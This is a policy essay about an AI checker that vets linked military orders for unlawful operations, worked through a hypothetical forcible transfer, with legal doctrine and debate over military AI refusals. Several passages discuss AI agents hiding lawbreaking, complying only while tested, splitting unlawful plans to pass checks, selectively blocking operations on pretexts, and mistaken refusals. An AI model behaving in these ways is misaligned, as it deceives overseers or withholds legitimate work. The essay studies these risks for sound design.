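An objection to the forcible transfer in Ostrel would do the most good in the first few days, when the evidence is weakest. By the time the evidence is strong, the residents may be gone. A legality check therefore needs responses suited to weak evidence as well as strong, and it needs to send them to someone who is not part of the plan.

### Early doubts and late proof

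When headquarters requisitions the buses on day 4, the record gives little reason for suspicion. On day 6, the day before the buses leave, the missing shelter order is a warning. Proof that nobody reached a shelter would come too late to stop the buses.

If the buses leave at 6 a.m. on day 7 and a lawyer needs 12 hours to read the file and reach someone who can stop the buses, the alert has to go out by 6 p.m. on day 6. If headquarters issues order 4 at 8 p.m., the choice is between holding the buses and letting them leave before the lawyer has finished.

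How much evidence a response needs depends on the harm it would do if the operation were lawful. Let *p* be the probability that the operation is unlawful, *B* the harm the response would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm the response would cause if it is not. The response does more good than harm on average if

*p / (1 − p) > C / B*

Suppose that blocking the buses would prevent 100 units of harm in a forcible transfer but cause 200 in an evacuation, because shells are about to fall on the town. Blocking is then justified only if *p*, the probability of a forcible transfer, is above two-thirds. Holding the buses for an hour to ask about shelter might prevent 20 units of harm in a transfer and cause 1 in an evacuation, so it is justified if *p* is above about 5 percent. If *p* is one in three, the invented estimate used earlier for a missing shelter order, the checker should ask but not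 block.

On day 4, the checker could approve the bus order and send a question about who the passengers will be. This would be even less disruptive, because the buses don't leave for another three days.

An objection on day 10 is too late to stop the transfer, but it can still stop engineers from demolishing the houses that the residents would need if they came home. Demolition is also harder to reverse than a bus journey, so there is more reason to hold order 6 on weak evidence.

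### Five ways to object

| Response | If the operation is a forcible transfer | If it is an evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the purpose | The commander can lie, but the answer goes on record | Costs a few minutes |
| Request the missing order | Headquarters must arrange shelter, invent it or admit there is none | May reveal a real oversight in time to fix it |
| Alert a legal adviser | A lawyer sees all the orders together | Takes hours of the lawyer's time |
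| Refuse one order | Stops the transfer if it depends on that order | May leave residents under fire |
| Refuse all linked orders | Stops the transfer unless headquarters works around the system | Blocks shelter and food as well as buses |

If a system asks only about an operation's purpose, headquarters can give a general answer such as "civilian safety". Asking for the missing order is better because a person or program can check the reply. It also helps an honest headquarters that forgot to arrange shelter. But a dishonest one could set up a few tents to satisfy the checker and still never let anyone return, so the record has to list the duty to bring people home as outstanding until they return.

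O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, write that an AI agent should probably consult human lawyers in some situations, but that consulting them on every legal question would make it much less efficient. They also describe a technique that sets out a legal argument as a graph, so that a reader can follow each step to the conclusion. An alert in that form would suit a lawyer with little time. For Ostrel, it could list the order to leave, the rule on shelter, the missing document and the buses' departure time.

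Before refusing one order, the checker has to consider what the remaining orders would do without it. If headquarters has already cut the fuel for the water pumps, blocking the buses leaves people in a town without water. Blocking the buses after half the residents have left may separate families. Either way, a partly blocked operation could be worse for the residents than a completed one. Refusing the fuel order instead would keep the water running, whether or not the transfer of residents is lawful.

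Refusing every linked order is the riskiest response, because one wrong link could halt an unrelated operation. Even when the links are correct, the system should not refuse orders that protect people, such as those for shelter, medical care and return.

### When the issuer is the suspect

Questions to headquarters work best if the commander there wants to obey the law. A commander who is hiding an operation's unlawful purpose learns from each question which gap in the cover story to fill. The commander's staff lawyer may be independent-minded, but the commander can keep the lawyer out of meetings or tell them the same false story.

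Armed forces already have ways to raise legal concerns outside the chain of command. US military law entitles a command's senior lawyer to communicate directly with the lawyer at a higher command. Pentagon policy also lets people report suspected violations of the law of war to the military police, a judge advocate or an inspector general, as well as through the chain of command.

The My Lai massacre is a reason to have more than one route for objections. US soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese civilians there in March 1968. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, reported the killings to his superiors that day, but the brigade commander's inquiry concluded that about 20 civilians had died by accident. The army began a full investigation only after Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who had not been at My Lai, collected accounts from men who had and, a year after the massacre, wrote to members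 of Congress and other officials. The crime was recognisable without a cross-order record, but the first report failed because it went to people with a reason to reject it.

A checker could choose who receives an alert by following the parent orders in its record upwards from Ostrel. It would send the alert to the first headquarters that had not issued or approved any of the linked orders. The Ostrel headquarters should not be able to change that route or see the alert.

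Going over a commander's head could damage an innocent officer's career if the alert is false, and it spreads the plan to more people. It would make sense for the system to ask the commander first when there is time, and to take its objection elsewhere if the answer proves false, if the missing order does not appear by its deadline, or if irreversible harm is hours away.

Alerting a higher headquarters doesn't work if the suspects are at the top of the chain of command. In the US campaign against alleged drug boats, the orders came from the president and the defence secretary, so there is no higher headquarters to alert, and the inspector general's review does not cover legality. The system could alert Congress, but Congress would probably have to pass a law before software could send it classified plans.

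The company that built the AI model would be a poor choice to receive the system's objections. It has no command authority and may lack the clearances. Involving it would also provoke the complaint Hegseth made to Amodei in February. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth said at their meeting that he would not let any company object to individual use cases.

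### How knowledge changes responsibility for a part

An alert can change the legal position of the people who receive it. Under the innocent-agent doctrine, someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime is responsible as if they had done it themselves, and the unknowing person is not guilty. The textbook example is a nurse who gives a patient an injection without knowing that a doctor has poisoned it.

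Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, compares this to a heist film in which only the mastermind knows the whole plan. He applies the doctrine to AI agents that hire people online for small physical jobs, and whose workers' liability probably depends on what they knew. In Ostrel, the mastermind is human and the workers are soldiers.

Several articles of the Rome Statute depend on knowledge:

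- Article 25(3)(a) covers people who commit a crime through another person, even if that other person is not criminally responsible. It could apply to the Ostrel commander.
- Article 25(3)(d) covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose. They must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or purpose, or know that the group intends the crime.
- Article 30 defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.
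- Article 33 allows a defence of superior orders only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.
- Article 28 makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power.

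The court applied Article 25(3)(d) in 2014 to Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. The judges found that he had helped supply weapons for an attack on the village of Bogoro, knowing that the attackers intended to commit crimes against the people there. Supplying buses could be the same kind of contribution if the supplier knew what they were for.

Suppose the officer in charge of the transport company receives only the bus order on day 4. She does not know that the commander wants to remove the residents permanently, so she lacks the knowledge that Article 25(3)(d) requires. On day 6 she gets an alert that the checker has found no shelter order. This gives her a reason to ask questions, but suspecting that the group intends a crime is not the same as knowing it. If a colleague then shows her the commander's plan and she sends the buses anyway, she could be liable under Article 25(3)(d)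 and would lose the defence in Article 33.

The general above the Ostrel commander is in a different position, because "should have known" is enough under Article 28. An unanswered alert in the general's inbox would be useful evidence for a prosecutor, even if the general never opened it.

If software told all thirty drivers that the operation was a forcible transfer, each would have to decide whether to believe it, with no way to check. A driver who refused could face a court-martial, since US courts presume that orders are lawful. A narrower message to the officer in charge, with permission to wait for an answer, would put less of the burden on people who know little about the operation.

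#### Many hands

The innocent-agent doctrine applies only if the person using the agent has a guilty mind. Krook also discusses the "many hands" problem, in which so many people in an organisation contribute to a bad outcome that no one is clearly responsible. If several staff officers each did their normal work and nobody noticed the missing shelter, a court might find no individual who knew enough to be guilty.

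An AI planner could make this more common. Suppose a commander tells one to clear Ostrel by day 7 and keep the area clear, and the planner produces the six orders. The commander may never have considered whether the residents would return. The planner has no legal personhood, and Krook notes that current law does not treat such software as having a guilty mind. For AI-assisted crime, he proposes, among other measures, liability for recklessness, and strict liability (liability without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge. Prosecutors would have to prove more under Article 30, which normally requires intent and knowledge.

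The state would be responsible for violating the Fourth Geneva Convention even if no one went to prison. State responsibility may lead to compensation or allow the residents to go home, but compared with the risk of prison, it gives the people who carry out the next operation less reason to ask what their part is for.

### The German railways and the deportations

The best-known historical case of divided work is the transport of Jews to ghettos, killing sites and death camps during the Holocaust. The historian Raul Hilberg described the role of the German state railway, the Reichsbahn, in *German Railroads/Jewish Souls* (1976).

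Adolf Eichmann's office in the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps, requested the trains. Transport officials found the engines and wagons, regional offices wrote the timetables, and local crews ran the trains. Accountants billed the SS at the third-class passenger rate, with children under ten at half price and those under four free, and gave a group discount for transports of at least 400 people. Most of these were ordinary procedures that the same staff used for soldiers and holidaymakers.

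The paperwork also contained evidence of what was happening. Timetables showed trains arriving at Treblinka full and leaving empty. The SS paid a one-way fare for the deportees and a return fare for their guards. Nothing corresponded to order 8 in the Ostrel example. A clerk who compared those entries over several months could have seen that thousands of people were arriving at a small station and none were leaving.

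Not all the railway staff were innocent agents. In July 1942 Albert Ganzenmüller, the second most senior official in the transport ministry, wrote to the SS that a train with 5,000 Jews was leaving Warsaw for Treblinka every day. Crews who took trains to the camps could see and smell much that was not in the timetable. Other officials later said they had known nothing, and the division of work made such claims harder to disprove. Ganzenmüller went on trial in 1973, but he had a heart attack within days and the court never reached a verdict.

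Officials such as Ganzenmüller would have learned little from a system that connected the timetables. Some junior clerks might have learned more, but the dictatorship they worked for had ordered the killings and would have punished anyone who tried to act on the alert. The case supports connecting the parts of an operation only where someone outside the plan has the power and the will to stop it.

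### Why some commanders may prefer not to know

If a checker connects the orders, the commander receives a timestamped written warning and must then investigate, stop the operation or risk having to explain the decision to a court. Without the checker, the commander might have been able to plausibly claim ignorance.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes demand for "AI henchmen", agents that break the law whenever it serves the person they work for. Such an agent might hide its lawbreaking from that person, who could then plausibly deny knowing about it. The person might also be able to erase the agent's memory, which would leave investigators with less evidence. The article cites research by Köbis and colleagues on people who state the result they want and "turn a blind eye to the modalities of achieving this goal".

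A commander could avoid a checker's warnings without openly rejecting it. The headquarters could keep its planning and logistics systems apart, delete entries after a week, or set the limits so high that nothing triggered an alert. Each could also have an honest reason, such as secrecy or too many false alarms.

Article 28 may reduce the incentive, because it covers commanders who should have known. A prosecutor could argue that a general who switched off the linking function should have known what it would have found. No international court is known to have ruled on such a case, and the general could reply that the function had produced hundreds of useless alerts. It would be safer for someone outside the headquarters to control the settings, and for the system to record who changes them and why.

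Honest commanders also have reasons to want the warnings. A request for the missing shelter order on day 6 could prevent a disaster they would be blamed for. If the operation is lawful, the answers help prove it because they were recorded at the time.

An officer could also misuse an approval by claiming that an order was lawful because the checker passed it, even though the checker had a record of only half the orders. An approval should therefore state what the checker examined, so that the officer cannot present it as a judgment on the whole operation.

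### Who should have the last word

The dispute over military AI has mostly been about whole categories of use, but the arguments also apply to an AI system that objects to one part of an operation.

#### Agents that follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Such agents would refuse unlawful instructions and unlawful ways of carrying out lawful ones. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a short version of the argument, says governments should verify that agents behave this way before giving them any power.

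The strongest reason to build the limit into the agent is that punishing governments afterwards works badly. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues lists legal immunities, possible pardons and the government's greater resources as obstacles. Human officials may still hold back because they fear prison or have a conscience. An AI agent would not have these restraints by default, so its designers have to build in a substitute.

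An agent can obey the law in each task of a split operation and still help to break it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* argues that an agent trained on the letter of the law may find the nearest plan that technically complies while defeating the law's purpose. An AI planner that learned to avoid unlawful orders might therefore divide an unlawful operation until every order passed as lawful. Training it on the purpose of the law would help, but it would then need the kind of moral and social judgment that the legal approach was meant to avoid.

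The same paper warns that an agent might comply only while it is being tested. A separate checker with its own record would partly address both problems. It would check the set of orders the planner produced, however well the planner had done in tests. It could still make the same mistakes as the planner if the same model ran both.

Refusals can also be wrong. The workshop report gives the example of an autonomous weapon that mistakenly declines to attack a lawful target, endangering the soldiers who rely on it. In an operation split into parts, one wrong refusal can affect every unit waiting for that part. This is a good reason to ask questions or pause briefly rather than refuse when the evidence comes from a pattern.

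#### Soldiers who would disobey

Amodei said in an interview quoted in Salon's *Hegseth threatens Anthropic over killer AI limits* that constitutional protections in the military depend on "humans who would, we hope, disobey illegal orders", and that fully autonomous weapons might remove those protections.

The argument is strongest for an operation that needs many people. Suppose it needs 20 soldiers, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If 20 copies of one AI model replace them and all respond in the same way, the chance is 5 percent. Real soldiers influence one another, so 64 percent is too high, but they would probably still differ more than identical copies do.

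Soldiers can refuse only what they recognise as unlawful. The 20 people who carry out Ostrel's orders do not know the operation's purpose, so they may already provide almost no safeguard against it. If so, replacing them with software would lose less than Amodei suggests, although a driver might still notice families crying at the northern road and ask where the shelter is. A checker could strengthen the human safeguard if it gave people enough information to ask such questions.

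People who object, or encourage others to, also need protection. Salon reports that the Justice Department tried and failed to indict a group of Democrats who had reminded troops of their duty to disobey illegal orders. Hegseth also tried to demote one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy pilot, but a judge blocked the demotion. An alert would do little good if the officer who received it expected to lose their career for acting on it.

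#### Commanders who answer to elected leaders

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, argues that it is undemocratic for companies to limit military use of their AI models. He says that Congress passes laws, agencies write the rules, and no company should add policies of its own (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants its commands to decide how to use AI models, for any lawful purpose.

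This is a serious argument, because Congress can question a commander and a court-martial can convict one, but neither can do that to a language model. A commander may also know things that the record leaves out. SecurityWeek reports that Michael said he needs a partner who is "not going to wig out in the middle". He meant the company, but a checker would have the same fault if it approved the first five orders of an evacuation and then refused the order for the buses.

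The reply is that the law binds commanders too, so a check based on that law adds no policy. Michael himself said that the Pentagon wants guardrails, provided they are "tuned for military applications". A request for the shelter order seems to fit that description. Disagreement begins when the commander's lawyers and the checker's designers interpret the law differently, and a democratic government has a good claim to have its own courts settle the question.

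Some people doubt how much checking the Pentagon would accept, because it reportedly wants fewer refusals. The Intercept obtained a contract document through a public records lawsuit, and its article *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the document defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security use with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the phrase came from an earlier draft that it rejected. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and then said it was not the final version. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. The later agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but it is fully redacted, so the public cannot compare the two.

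Even the draft wording can be read innocently. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and an armed force would reasonably want a model that would help. But a refusal rate counts both correct and mistaken refusals, so a supplier could reduce it by removing either kind. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. She also said she was worried about private companies making wartime decisions that are the duty of states, which is close to the Pentagon's complaint.

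One compromise would separate planning from legal checking. The model that plans routes and writes orders could refuse very little, while a checker under government control would flag possible legal problems with the operation as a whole. Contracts could then require separate measurements of mistaken refusals and missed violations.

#### A veto over whole campaigns

When Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, he accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the US military, according to The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash*. Anthropic could not see individual orders, so the accusation would be stronger against a checker that had a record of every order in a campaign and could refuse all the linked ones.

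A system that can block orders could stop an army at a critical moment. If every headquarters used the same model, one mistake about the law could halt operations everywhere on the same day. A model with aims of its own could block some operations and let others pass, giving a plausible legal reason each time.

Limiting the checker to asking, alerting and holding would prevent most of this, provided someone could always release the hold. But if that person were the Ostrel commander, the hold would be useless against a deliberate forcible transfer. Only a named officer at the headquarters that receives the alert should be able to release it, after hearing from a lawyer and recording a reason.

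The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers its objection, and the rule can differ between orders. A hold on the evacuation buses could expire after a few hours, because people may die if they have to wait. A hold on demolishing the evacuees' houses could last until someone replies, unless an engineer reports that a building is about to collapse.
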